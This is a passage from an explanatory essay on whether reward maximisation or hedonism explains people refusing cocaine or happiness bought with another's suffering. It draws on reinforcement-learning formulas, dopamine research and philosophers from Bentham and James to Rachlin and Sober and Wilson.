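# Refusing bliss at others' expense, and whether reward explains what people prefer

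## The two refusals and the argument built on them

Reward maximisation, as a theory of human motivation, is the claim that people choose whatever they expect to bring them the most reward. In its older form, which philosophers have debated for centuries, the reward is pleasure. The newer form uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn by trial and error, with actions that lead to reward becoming more likely. Opponents of both forms point to things people turn down, and to two refusals in particular.

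In one refusal, a woman believes that cocaine would feel very good, better than anything else she could do that evening. A friend offers her some for free, and she says no.

The other refusal concerns a bargain that nobody can really offer: lasting happiness, on condition that someone else suffers for it. The philosopher William James described a version of it in 1891. The woman believes that the offer is genuine and that she would be happy for the rest of her life, but she turns it down because of what would happen to the other person.

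The two cases have opposite weaknesses as evidence. People do actually decline cocaine, but they have many reasons besides a lack of interest in reward, including the comedown, the price, the law and the fear of addiction. The bargain removes such reasons by stipulating that the happiness lasts and has no drawbacks for the recipient, but then the only evidence is what people say they would do. The motives also differ, since someone may decline cocaine purely for her own sake, while the woman who refuses the bargain apparently does so for someone else's.

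### The argument in steps

The same argument fits both cases.

1. If a person's preferences are reward maximisation, then of two options she takes the one she believes will bring her more reward.
2. She believes that accepting (the cocaine, or the bargain) will bring her more reward than refusing.
3. She refuses.
4. Therefore her preferences are not reward maximisation.

The argument is valid as long as "reward" keeps the same meaning throughout, so anyone who accepts the first three steps must also accept the fourth. Critics have to dispute a premise or show that the meaning of "reward" changes.

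One person who knowingly takes the less rewarding option is enough to refute the claim that all people maximise reward. We cannot infer from this how common refusal is. If one person in a thousand turned the bargain down and the rest took it, the claim would be false but would still describe nearly everybody fairly. A single refusal does not refute the weaker claim that most people maximise reward, which can only be tested by counting refusers.

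One refusal is also weak evidence about a person's other choices. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, denies that people mainly aim at reward, but in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) he grants that how things feel usually moves them to some degree. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Someone who would choose the pleasure in that case could still refuse the bargain.

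The argument depends heavily on a few cases, so each must be a real refusal by someone of whom step 2 is true. A person who gives the noble answer to impress an interviewer does not qualify, because she has not refused anything. A person who refuses but thinks the high is overrated does not qualify either, because step 2 is false of her.

### Adding up reward over time

Step 2 leaves open the stretch of time over which accepting brings "more reward", and for cocaine this matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning has a standard way of adding up. At each moment the learner receives a single number, the reward signal, which may be positive or negative. The quantity to maximise is the discounted sum of those numbers:

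G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that cocaine brings a reward of 10 tonight and a loss of 1 on every day afterwards, and that refusing brings 0. At γ = 0.9 the later losses add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the total is +1 and a reward maximiser accepts. If she is more patient, with γ = 0.95, the losses add up to 19, the total is −9, and she refuses even though she believes that cocaine would feel wonderful. So in the cocaine case step 2 has to be about the whole sum, and someone can grant that the high would be good without granting step 2.

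Discounting can't explain why someone would refuse the bargain. A reward of 1 on every day from now on adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.95, so the offer is worth more to a more patient person. Anyone who claims that the refuser is maximising reward must find a negative term elsewhere in the sum.

The formula is an engineering convention, and some researchers who regard the brain as a reinforcement learner doubt that it computes a sum of this form.

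### Value and prediction error

A learner cannot see its future rewards, so it estimates them. Its value function, V, estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow from each situation s. A situation can have a high value without bringing any reward itself. The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen uses the example of an Olympic gold medal in *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a chapter on reward and suffering. The medal satisfies neither hunger nor thirst, and people want it because a long chain of cultural meanings and learned estimates connects it to more basic rewards.

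The learner improves its estimates by means of the prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, s is the situation the learner was in, s′ is the situation it has just reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The term r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of how good s was, made with slightly later information. V(s) is the old estimate, and δ is the gap between them. The learner closes part of the gap by adding αδ to V(s), where α (alpha) is a fraction that sets how fast it learns.

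Take a child who has never had apple juice. On Monday a carton stands on the table, and since it means nothing to her, V(carton) = 0. She takes a sip, which brings a reward of 10, and nothing further follows, so V(s′) = 0 too. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. Then

δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10,

and the carton's value rises from 0 to 5. On Tuesday the same sip gives δ = 10 − 5 = 5, and the value rises to 7.5. If the sips go on, the value approaches 10 and the error approaches 0. The juice is as sweet as ever but it is no longer news.

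On Wednesday her father opens the fridge and she sees the carton inside. The opening door had a value of 0, so seeing the carton gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 0 = 6.75 before she tastes anything, and the door's value rises to about 3.4. If the carton then turns out to be empty, δ = 0 + 0 − 7.5 = −7.5.

Learning like the child's is model-free, meaning it relies only on past outcomes. At the end of the nineteenth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in a box that opened when they pressed a lever, with fish waiting afterwards. Over successive trials the cats pressed the lever more often, which they could do without understanding the mechanism. Model-based learning adds a learned picture of how the world works, which the learner can use to plan and to judge actions it has never tried.

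If the woman has never taken cocaine, no past reward from it has raised its value for her, just as no sip had raised the carton's value before Monday. Her belief that it would feel very good comes from her model of the world, and mainly from what other people have told her. Step 1 assumes that a reward maximiser is moved by this kind of belief, about reward it has never received. A purely model-free learner has no such beliefs, so they could not move it.

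### Dopamine, pleasure and wireheading

In the 1990s neuroscientists found that some brain cells behave much like δ. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning*, set out a theory of dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine across wide areas of the brain. In the theory, these cells become more active than at rest when the prospect of reward turns out better than predicted, and less active than at rest when it turns out worse. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, combined this theory with work on primates, whose dopamine neurons apparently signal errors in predicting rewarding events.

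Recordings from monkeys look much like the child's week. An unexpected drop of juice sets off a burst of firing in dopamine neurons. As the monkey learns which cue comes before the juice, this burst shrinks and another appears at the cue. If the juice then fails to come, firing falls below the resting rate at about the moment it was due. The match is imperfect. Some dopamine neurons do not behave this way, and the simple version of the formula implies that when juice arrives early, firing should dip at the usual time, which it does not.

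Hyvärinen thinks the feeling of pleasure depends mainly on opioids, another family of chemical messengers, and that dopamine has more to do with learning and choosing actions. In his view, people who have concluded that dopamine is the chemical of pleasure are probably wrong. The juice example also suggests that pleasure and prediction error are different. Once the child fully expects her juice, δ is zero when she sips it, but she presumably still enjoys it. At the fridge, δ was 6.75 before she had drunk any. Hyvärinen does connect pleasure with outcomes that are better than expected, so the two may still be related. Turner says he does not know how they are related in the brain, but he does not think they are the same.

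Animal experiments can only partly settle whether reward explains what people prefer. Schultz (2015) writes in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that rewards produce learning, approach, choices and emotions, and that the emotions are hard to investigate in animals. Recordings from a monkey's dopamine neurons are therefore much better evidence about how the monkey learns than about how a juice reward feels to it.

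Cocaine acts on this system directly by blocking the removal of dopamine from the junctions between nerve cells, which amplifies the signal regardless of what the user has done. This is close to wireheading, which means triggering the reward signal directly instead of bringing about what normally produces it. The match is not exact because dopamine resembles δ more than it resembles r.

The bargain need not involve wireheading. The happiness on offer could come from friendship, good health and interesting work, because the objection is to the harm to others. A person might therefore refuse every chemical shortcut to happiness but accept the bargain, or enjoy cocaine at weekends but refuse the bargain. An explanation of one refusal may therefore not explain the other.

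### Four things called reward

"Reward" has so far meant at least four different things, and the argument is stronger for some of them than for others. It is easy to slip from one meaning to another because, as Turner points out, the everyday word suggests pleasure.

The argument is strongest if reward means pleasure, or how good an experience feels to the person having it. People have beliefs about what will feel good and can report them, and the bargain stipulates that the woman believes she would be happy. To explain her refusal, a defender of the pleasure theory has to say that she does not quite believe the offer, or that she is avoiding some pain the description left out. The cocaine case is easier for the defender to explain, since a long comedown can outweigh the pleasure of a short high, as it did in the invented figures.

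By contrast, hardly anyone has beliefs about their own reward signal, which is a number in a machine or whatever plays the corresponding part in a brain. There may not even be a single signal to have beliefs about. Brains more probably contain many signals that register good and bad events, with r as a theorist's summary of their joint effect. This weakens step 2. Step 1 is weaker still, because the signal acts after the event, by changing what the learner does next time, and the update rule doesn't require a learner to forecast the signal and choose by the forecast. Textbooks do commonly describe the learner's aim as maximising reward, and Turner, who argues against that description partly from the fact that people can avoid drugs, thinks many experts believe it literally. A refusal is evidence against the thesis that people aim at the signal, but not against the thesis that earlier signals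 formed their present tastes and scruples.

The reward function is the rule that determines how much of the signal each situation produces. In people, inborn drives supposedly play this part, making food good when one is hungry and injury bad, though nobody has completed the list. The argument depends on what the list contains. Suppose it includes an entry that makes the thought of another person's suffering unpleasant in its own right. Then accepting the bargain would bring some unpleasantness that the words "lasting happiness" conceal, and step 2 may be false. The bargain is a strong objection to a reward function with no entry for other people. If there is such an entry, the strength of the objection depends on how much weight the entry has, which the refusal alone cannot establish.

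Finally, "people maximise reward" may mean that they choose whatever their own value function ranks highest. Her refusal is then the best evidence of that ranking, and it implies that refusing ranked higher, so step 2 fails whenever step 3 holds. Neither a refusal nor an acceptance could count against this version, so it predicts nothing until somebody measures her value estimates by some means other than watching her choose.

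Two people can therefore argue about the refusals for a long time without disagreeing, because one is talking about pleasure and the other about the value function. The first thinks the refutation is obvious, and the second cannot see what there was to refute.

### Five views of the refusals

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. On this view, a woman who refuses the bargain must in some way expect to feel worse if she accepts it. Other philosophers and psychologists accept the reason she gives and hold that some concern for other people does not come from pleasure.

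Turner holds a third view, that reward shapes what a person values without becoming the thing she values, so refusals are unsurprising in a creature trained by reward. On a fourth view, reinforcement learning predicts the refusals if applied correctly, because the thought of someone else's suffering can itself be punishing, and a drug that a person has never taken cannot yet have changed her value function.

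The fifth view rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that one can describe every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. Anyone who holds this view can write a reward function for the woman who refuses as easily as for the woman who accepts.

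## The view that people always pursue their own pleasure or reward

Psychological hedonists accept that people turn down cocaine and might turn down the bargain, but they hold that people who do so are still pursuing their own pleasure. Jeremy Bentham put the view most famously in 1780, when he called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Chris Heathwood (2006) thinks such claims are most naturally read as empirical psychology. On that reading, the view is not true by definition, and a refusal could in principle show that it is false.

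### The case for the view

Someone who wants a pay rise may say that she wants it to pay for a holiday, and that she wants the holiday because it would be pleasant. Few people would then ask why she wants something pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "simple picture" on which pleasure is a feature of momentary experience, obviously good in itself and therefore attractive to whoever feels it. Hedonists use this picture to explain all motivation. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson 2016) argues against this form of hedonism but still calls it the most plausible kind of egoism, because it is hard to see why anyone would want wealth or power unless having them felt good.

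Another argument starts from the fact that people have to choose between very different things, such as visiting a sick aunt, sleeping or going to the cinema on a free afternoon. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) argues that people must have some way of weighing any behaviour against any other that might replace it, and that they do this by comparing the rewards they expect. If so, a person must weigh compassion for the aunt on the same scale as tiredness. This is a good argument for a common scale, but a weaker one for the claim that the scale measures how experiences feel.

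Hedonists also have an explanation for ideals that seem unrelated to pleasure. Bentham, James Mill, John Stuart Mill and Alexander Bain traced many of them to association, the process by which an idea that has often accompanied pleasure or pain comes to feel good or bad itself. John Stuart Mill's example was money, which people first want for what it buys and sometimes end up wanting for its own sake. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for sharing and scold her for hitting may come to find another child's crying unpleasant, even when nobody is there to scold her. William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, credited these writers with showing that many human ideals must have arisen this way.

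In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo published "The Reward Event and Motivation", and in 1995 a book setting out a "reward event theory" of motivation and value. Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, counts her among the philosophers who think pleasure is a felt quality of some experiences that attracts and motivates us by itself. Anyone who looks for the reward event in the brain has to decide whether it is the feeling of pleasure or the dopamine signal involved in learning, since the two are probably different.

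### Guilt, revulsion and upbringing

A hedonist can explain a refusal of the bargain in three ways, and they are easy to run together.

One explanation is that the woman expects to feel guilty. The psychologists Edmund Fantino and Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino gave this kind of explanation for someone who runs into a burning building to save another person's child. By risking her life, she avoids living with the knowledge that she let the child die. Someone who declines cocaine may similarly expect to despise herself in the morning.

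Or the thought of accepting may be unpleasant now. The woman reaches for the pen, pictures the other person and feels sick. She puts the pen down and the feeling goes away. She has not predicted how she will feel next year.

In James's version of the bargain, millions of people could be permanently happy on condition that one lost soul led a life of lonely torture. He thought we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness on those terms, even as we felt an impulse to clutch at it. A hedonist can agree with all of that, but James was arguing about where the feeling comes from. He thought association could not have produced it, just as it cannot fully explain seasickness, the terror of high places or fainting at the sight of blood.

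The remaining explanation, which James rejected, is that pleasures and pains over many years have attached a bad feeling to the idea of other people's suffering, as they did for the child who learned to share. This explains both the revulsion and why some people refuse calmly, out of habit. Matthew Silverstein also appeals to where our desires came from in his reply to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary offer of simulated bliss that harms nobody.

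### What if she will forget?

Some invented figures help to separate these explanations. If the woman's life as it is counts as 0 and the bargain brings her a pleasure of 1 every day, that adds up to 20 at γ = 0.95, as before. If she also expects guilt to subtract 1.5 every day, each day comes to −0.5 and the total is −10, so she refuses. Patience makes no difference here, because every day is negative.

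This woman expects a net −0.5 every day, so she has not accepted the offer's premise that she will be happy. A hedonist may reply that hardly anyone could accept it, because we all know that a person who did such a thing would feel dreadful.

Now suppose the offer comes with a reliable drug that will erase her memory of the bargain overnight, and that nobody will ever tell her about it. Her guilt would then last one day. That day is still worth −0.5, but every later day is worth 1, and the later days add up to 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19, for a total of 18.5. If expected guilt was her only reason for refusing, she should now accept, so if she believes the drug will work and still refuses, she must have had some other reason.

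The revulsion explanation still applies after the change, because she must decide before she forgets and knows what she is deciding. So does the explanation from upbringing, since the drug does not alter her childhood. Her upbringing may even explain why some people in her position would still dread the guilt. A man on a glass floor can be frightened even though he knows it will hold him. Similarly, someone who has learned over thirty years that remorse follows cruelty may feel dread when she pictures the bargain, even if she believes the drug will work.

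So a refusal in the forgetting case would be evidence against one hedonist explanation but not against two others. Nobody can offer such a drug, but the psychologist C. Daniel Batson addressed the same problem in experiments on helping, using choices that people can actually make.

### The most pleasant future and the most pleasant plan

Hedonists who appeal to revulsion still have to say how it affects the choice. They could count it as one more unpleasant feeling. Suppose signing feels so awful that it takes 30 off the first day. The total in the forgetting case falls from 18.5 to −11.5, and she refuses. But a large enough pleasure would still change her mind. If the bargain brought a pleasure of 2 a day, the first day would come to −29.5 and the later days to 38, and she would accept for a total of 8.5. She would also accept if a tranquilliser made signing painless. Yet many people who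 are horrified by the bargain would presumably find it no more acceptable with a tranquilliser.

The other possibility is that she chooses the plan that feels most pleasant to imagine. Suppose imagining the happy years feels like +6 and imagining the victim feels like −8. Accepting then totals −2 and refusing 0, so she refuses. The forgetting drug does not change her choice, because she still imagines the victim when she decides. Nor does the tranquilliser, because she is not yet sedated and has to imagine sedating herself in order to do this to someone. Doubling the promised happiness might raise +6 only to +7, because feelings about imagined amounts need not double when the amounts do.

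Carruthers holds, roughly, that when a person making a decision imagines doing something, networks in her brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that feeling becomes part of how she represents the outcome. In his view, to desire something is to have a representation of it that includes pleasure. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, similarly argues that imagining the future must itself be rewarding, or it could not compete for our attention.

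Garson draws a related distinction between two types of hedonism. Under inferential hedonism, a person wants anything other than pleasure only because she believes that getting it will bring her pleasure. Under reinforcement hedonism, she can want anything for its own sake, including another person's welfare, but the desire lasts only if it is in fact associated with pleasure. The pleasure of imagining the outcome is enough to sustain it. In Garson's example, a monk may want sex all his life without ever having it, because he enjoys the thought. Someone may also want revenge and enjoy imagining it, knowing she probably wouldn't enjoy taking it. If she always chose what she believed would be her most pleasant future, she would give up the revenge.

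The claim that people choose their most pleasant future is fairly easy to test in principle. The woman can say which future she thinks would feel better, and if she sincerely names one and chooses the other, the claim is false of her. The claim that people choose the plan that is most pleasant to contemplate is much harder to refute. Her refusal fits this claim whatever she believes about the future, as long as the thought of accepting felt worse. If our only evidence that it felt worse is that she refused, this claim has the same flaw as the claim that people follow their own value function.

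A fair test would need a separate measure of her feelings while she considered each option, before she chose. Someone who found it delightful to imagine accepting and dreary to imagine refusing, but refused anyway, would be a counterexample. Such people may be easiest to find among those doing dull duties. Garson suggests that reinforcement hedonism could also turn out false if some brain process, such as dopamine signalling, both caused pleasure and strengthened desires, since the pleasure itself might then do nothing to sustain the desires. He does not think the present evidence settles this.

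Hedonists concede much of their view if they say that people choose the plan that is pleasant to contemplate. The woman may then be aiming to prevent the victim's suffering rather than to feel pleasure, with her feelings as the means by which that aim motivates her. Garson accepts this and offers reinforcement hedonism as a compromise, which allows that people can want others to do well for its own sake.

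### Rachlin's comparison with self-control

In 2002 the psychologist Howard Rachlin defended a version of the reward view that does not depend on feelings. As a behaviourist, he looked for the causes of an action in patterns of behaviour and their consequences. He thought explanations based on pleasure had become circular, because psychologists kept adding new pleasures about as fast as they found behaviour to explain. He measured the value of something by whether a person or animal would choose it over the alternatives.

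His model for unselfishness was a drinker trying to stay sober. On any given evening the drinker would rather have the drink. He would also rather have a sober year than a drunken one, but a year consists of evenings, and on none of them does refusing look like the better option. Rachlin stated the problem in terms of a brief activity lasting a time t and a longer one lasting n times as long:

1. The person prefers the whole of the longer activity to n repetitions of the brief one.
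2. She prefers the brief activity to a piece of the longer one that lasts only t.

When both conditions hold, choosing the piece of the longer activity takes self-control. It is also altruistic if a group benefits more from that choice than from the brief activity. Rachlin's example was the woman who runs into the burning building. He thought she would not go in if she stopped to weigh the harms and benefits of this one act. She goes in because it is part of a pattern she values so much that she would rather risk death than break it.

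This explains both refusals in the same way. Each woman turns down something she would choose if she considered it on its own. The woman offered cocaine would enjoy this evening more if she took it, but she prefers a life without it. The woman offered the bargain would gain by accepting, but she prefers a life in which she does not profit from other people's suffering.

Rachlin often had his lecture audiences play a game with a similar structure. Ten people each chose X or Y for imaginary money. Everyone received $100 for each person who chose Y, and those who chose X received another $300. A player was always $200 better off choosing X, whatever the others did. Yet everyone got $1,000 if all ten chose Y, compared with $300 if all ten chose X. Usually about half chose Y, although the choices were anonymous and nobody could repay them. Rachlin thought these people were treating the game as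 one more occasion in a life that also included voting, tipping and not littering.

In Rachlin's laboratory, people playing alone for points showed more self-control when their choices came in groups of three than when the choices were evenly spaced. People in a repeated game with a partner who copied their last move also cooperated more when the rounds came in groups of four. These results fit his idea that grouping choices into patterns makes both self-control and cooperation easier. Rachlin acknowledged the vast difference in scale between these experiments and the burning building example.

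The forgetting drug is not a problem for Rachlin, because he located the value in what the woman does over her life, and accepting would break that pattern whether or not she remembered it. The lasting happiness is more of a problem. He assumed that habitual altruism is a happier way to live than habitual selfishness, and the corresponding assumption about cocaine is plausible enough. But the bargain offers a lifetime of happiness for a single selfish act. If the value of a pattern is the happiness it brings, condition 1 fails and she should accept. If its value depends on which whole life she would choose, her refusal is consistent with the theory, but that refusal is also our main evidence for the value.

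### Objections and Rachlin's replies

The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander raised a related difficulty. He asked how a behaviourist can say that someone who chose the unselfish act preferred the selfish one, if people's choices reveal their preferences. Rachlin answered that one can test preferences for a whole pattern of behaviour and for its parts separately. A hungry rat chooses pressing a lever and eating over doing neither, but it chooses not to press if pressing brings no food. The rat therefore prefers the pattern while disliking part of it. This answer works well for rats, but as Rachlin admitted, nobody can offer a person a choice between whole lives and then see what that person does in a second life.

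The psychologist Jonathan Baron argued that people who think in patterns overlook an option. A drinker may think he must choose between getting drunk every night from now on and always being moderate, but he could get drunk tonight and be moderate afterwards. The bargain comes only once, so an exception for it is especially easy to make. The woman could accept it and be kind to everyone from then on. Rachlin compared breaking a pattern to finding that a recording of a symphony lacks its last three minutes, which for him would ruin the whole hour. Randolph Grace and colleagues objected that someone who acts altruistically 99 per cent of the time is still altruistic. Baron suspected that illusions help keep people loyal to such patterns. Rachlin replied that people who make great sacrifices do not generally regret them and sometimes make them again, so they are probably not deceiving themselves.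 Even if he is right about that, he has not shown that one exception would do the woman more harm than a lifetime of happiness would do her good.

Other critics thought helping needs no self-control because it is immediately rewarding. Ainslie and Nick Haslam argued that sharing another person's feelings is a reward in itself, and that young children show concern for others too early for it to depend on learned foresight. The economist Herbert Gintis cited an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players paid to punish others who had contributed too little to a common fund. The groups changed after every round, so the punishers could not benefit from any improvement. They reported being angry. Rachlin asked why they would express anger by paying to punish others when they could have pounded the table for free.

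He also doubted that one person's reward can strengthen another person's behaviour. If you put a dollar into a drinks machine and a stranger walks off with the can, you are unlikely to put in another. He thought it equally unlikely that people chose Y in his lecture game because they cared more about the other players' gains than about their own $200. But switching from X to Y gives the other nine players a total of $900. Anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than about 22 cents of her own has reason to choose Y, so ordinary concern for other people could explain many of those choices.

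### Butler's objection

If helping is immediately rewarding, something must make it so. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in sermons he published in 1726 that food pleases us because we have an appetite for it, and that without an appetite we would enjoy bread no more than a stone. Similarly, someone who rescues a stranger is pleased because she wanted the stranger to be safe, so her pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure.

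The objection also applies to guilt. In the worked example, guilt subtracted 1.5 a day from the woman's total, but she would feel little guilt about accepting the bargain if she did not care what happened to the victim. A hedonist who explains the refusal by expected guilt therefore seems to rely on the concern for others that the explanation was supposed to replace.

The hedonist can answer that pleasure sometimes comes before desire. A child may enjoy her first taste of something sweet without having wanted it, and want it from then on. Carruthers thinks philosophers who explain pleasure by desire have the order backwards. He points out that people often take pleasure in finishing a tedious job without wanting the job to continue or wanting to start another. Guilt may not require earlier concern for others either. If a child's parents scold her whenever she makes her brother cry, his crying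 may come to distress her as a dentist's chair distresses other children. Butler has therefore not shown that the desire to help must come first.

This answer is about where her distress came from. It doesn't settle what the grown woman wants when she thinks of the victim. She might want the victim's suffering to stop, or she might only want her own discomfort to stop. If she only wanted to end her discomfort, it would be enough to stop thinking about the victim, and the forgetting drug would let her do that permanently.

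## The view that some concern for others does not come from pleasure

James used the bargain to argue about where preferences come from, a question he kept separate from whether accepting it would be wrong. Speaking to the Yale Philosophical Club in 1891, he divided ethics into three questions. The psychological question is how our moral ideas arose, the metaphysical question is what words like "good" and "obligation" mean, and the casuistic question is how to weigh one good against another. The bargain comes up under the psychological question. Michael Slater, in *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Belief*, finds a consequentialist theory in the address, one that judges acts by their results. James thought that every desire creates some obligation, in proportion to its size, so the desires of millions of people might well outweigh those of one tortured soul. Someone could share James's horror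 at the bargain and still conclude from James's theory that it should be accepted.

### What James granted and what he denied

James credited Bentham, the Mills and Bain with tracing many ideals to association, and he conceded that the vaguer our idea of a thing's goodness is, the more mysterious its source will seem. But he denied that association explains everything people care about. His counterexamples included bashfulness, the love of music, the passion for mathematics and the love of drunkenness. He thought these were side effects of how the brain happens to be built, and he put many moral feelings, including the scruple about the lost soul, in the same class.

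The lost soul suits his purpose because all the pleasure comes from accepting the offer. If people simply come to like whatever has gone with pleasure, they should like an offer that outdoes every utopia, especially when the one sufferer is too far away to trouble them. Yet he expected his audience to feel horror at once, and he concluded that this must be a separate kind of feeling, which the brain produces without learning it from past pleasures and pains.

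His argument does not depend on anyone refusing the bargain, and he did not say whether people's horror at it would outweigh their impulse to take the happiness. Even if everyone at Yale had accepted, their horror at doing so would still have needed an explanation. The argument against reward maximisation, by contrast, fails unless someone actually refuses.

### Does the feeling have to be inborn?

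The speed of a feeling is poor evidence that it is unlearned. An adult notices a misspelt word at once, though she had to learn to spell. Likewise, the child who had learned about apple juice responded to the carton as soon as the fridge door opened.

James could answer that nobody has ever met this bargain, so nobody could have learned to dislike it, but people meet small versions of it throughout childhood. If a girl keeps quiet while her brother takes the blame for a window she broke, her parents will scold her. After enough episodes like that, she may dislike any offer in which she does well because someone else does badly. The fact that the horror seems to come from nowhere doesn't help James either, since he had already conceded that learned ideals can seem mysterious.

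His better argument was that some moral feelings go against everything a person's society has taught. He mentioned Tolstoy, who rejected retribution when nearly all of tradition favoured it. It is hard to absorb a view from people who do not hold it. The argument works less well for the bargain, because parents and churches do teach children not to profit from other people's suffering.

Comparing people with different upbringings would be a fairer test of whether the horror is inborn. If it appeared even in societies that did not teach it, it would be more likely to be inborn. James's only evidence was his own reaction and the one he expected from his listeners at Yale.

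Even if people learn the feeling, they may still care about the victim for the victim's own sake. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2016) imagines a teenager who runs every day because he hopes to make the Olympic team. He eventually realises he will never be fast enough, but he still wants his daily run. Stich also imagines Emma, who as a child obeys her community's moral rules because she thinks God will punish her otherwise. She later stops believing in the punishment but still wants to obey some of the rules. Stich thinks such cases are probably common. They could be rare only if the mind recorded the belief behind each desire and deleted the desire whenever the belief changed.

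A hedonist will say that Tom enjoys running and that Emma would feel uneasy about breaking the rules. Stich did not try to refute this. He assumed for the sake of argument that some people care about others for their own sake, and asked where such concern might come from. His examples do show that a motive's being learned does not make it selfish. An inborn motive could also be selfish, since an inborn horror of other people's suffering might move us only because it is unpleasant to feel. So James could be right about where the feeling comes from, and the hedonist could still be right about what people want.

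### Dostoevsky's and Le Guin's versions

In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his younger brother Alyosha to imagine that he is building a world in which everyone will finally be happy, but that he can only build it by torturing one small child to death. Ivan asks whether Alyosha would agree to be the architect on those terms, and Alyosha says no. Ivan then asks whether the people he was building it for would accept their happiness at that price and stay happy for ever. Alyosha cannot believe that they would.

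Ursula Le Guin gave her 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" a subtitle crediting the theme to James, and later explained that she had forgotten Dostoevsky's version. The happiness of the city of Omelas depends on one child who lives in filth in a locked basement room. If anyone brought the child out and comforted it, the city's happiness would end that day. The citizens all know this, and some have been to see the child. Many who see it are upset for a long time and then find reasons to accept the arrangement. A few walk out of the city alone and never come back.

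Whether a refusal is evidence about motivation depends a great deal on whether the person refusing would have been among the happy. Ivan does not say what the architect would gain, so we learn little from Alyosha's refusal of happiness for everyone else about whether he would refuse his own pleasure. The people who leave Omelas do give up their own happiness, so their case is closer to that of the woman who refuses the bargain. For a claim about what is right, the number of people who lose by a refusal may matter more, since Alyosha's would deprive all of humanity of happiness and the woman would lose only her own.

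It also matters whether refusing helps the victim. If Alyosha refuses, nobody tortures the child. Those who walk away from Omelas do not free the child, and they know it, so they cannot be leaving to help. They may not want to live on someone else's misery. James described a similar feeling when he called it hideous to enjoy happiness after deliberately accepting it on such terms.

Someone with that feeling might not particularly want the victim to be well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, John Doris, Stephen Stich and two colleagues point out that many desires, such as the desire to do one's duty or to obey God, concern neither one's own interests nor another person's welfare. If the woman refuses only because she wants to do her duty for its own sake, then hedonism is false, but her refusal is no evidence that she cares about the other person.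 Whether the citizens of Omelas ought to free the child instead of leaving is a moral question that has no bearing on why they left.

The victim's distance could also help us identify people's motives. The lost soul is on the "far-off edge of things", while some people in Omelas have looked at the child through a doorway. If real people refused the bargain only after seeing the victim, their distress at the sight would probably explain part of the refusal. Few moral theories would accept the bargain merely because the victim was out of sight. The victim's innocence matters more morally, and Ivan chooses a child so that nobody can say the victim deserved it.

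Dostoevsky and Le Guin invented their characters. Le Guin has most people stay in Omelas, which is evidence of what she found believable, and readers who feel they would leave have not had to give anything up.

### Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument

Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, looked to natural selection for evidence of concern for others. In *Unto Others* (1998) they asked what parents want when they look after their children. Their argument depends on the difference between instrumental and ultimate desires. A desire is instrumental if a person has it only because she believes satisfying it will help satisfy another desire, as when she wants to catch a bus to get to work. A desire is ultimate if she wants something for its own sake.

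Nearly all parents want their children to be well. Hedonists hold that parents want this only as a means to their own pleasure. Altruists, as the term is used here, hold that some parents want their child's welfare for its own sake, though they may also want pleasure.

Biologists use "altruism" differently, to mean behaviour that lowers an organism's own genetic success and raises another's. Even a plant can be altruistic in that sense. Parental care usually isn't, because a mother who keeps her children alive passes on more of her genes. Sober and Wilson could therefore assume that selection favoured parental care and ask which motives selection was likely to have produced.

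They compared three designs:

- The parent wants the child's welfare for its own sake.
- She wants only pleasure and the absence of pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly.
- She has both kinds of motive.

Selection can only favour a design that some ancestors already had, and it tends to favour one that uses little energy and works reliably. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that altruistic motives were less likely than hedonistic ones to have arisen in parents, or that they would have taken more energy to build. They thought altruistic parents would have cared for their children more reliably. Human children need care for years, and parents who often failed to provide it would have had few grandchildren.

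Part of their case was that a hedonistic parent depends on a link between believing that her child is in trouble and feeling bad about it. The link will sometimes fail, and even when it works, the feeling has to be strong enough to outweigh the attractions of ice cream or a massage. Stephen Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, was not convinced, because fear works in the same indirect way. Someone who sees a tiger on the path has to fear it much more than she fears stubbing a toe as she runs. People could have evolved an ultimate desire to protect themselves from danger, with no fear involved, but they evolved fear. He also credits Edouard Machery with noticing that an altruistic parent's desire for her child's welfare likewise has to be stronger than her other ultimate desires.

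Sober and Wilson also argued that two motives are more reliable than one. In an invented example, a parent's wish for pleasure leads her to help her child on 90 occasions out of 100, and a separate concern for the child would do the same. If the two fail independently, both fail on only one occasion in 100, so she helps on 99. But if the wish for pleasure already worked 99 times out of 100, an equally good backup would add less than one further occasion. Stich replied that backups have drawbacks and that natural selection often doesn't produce them. People have no spare heart or liver, for example. Nobody had shown that the benefits of a second motive for parental care would outweigh its drawbacks.

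### The parent who learns that helping does not pay

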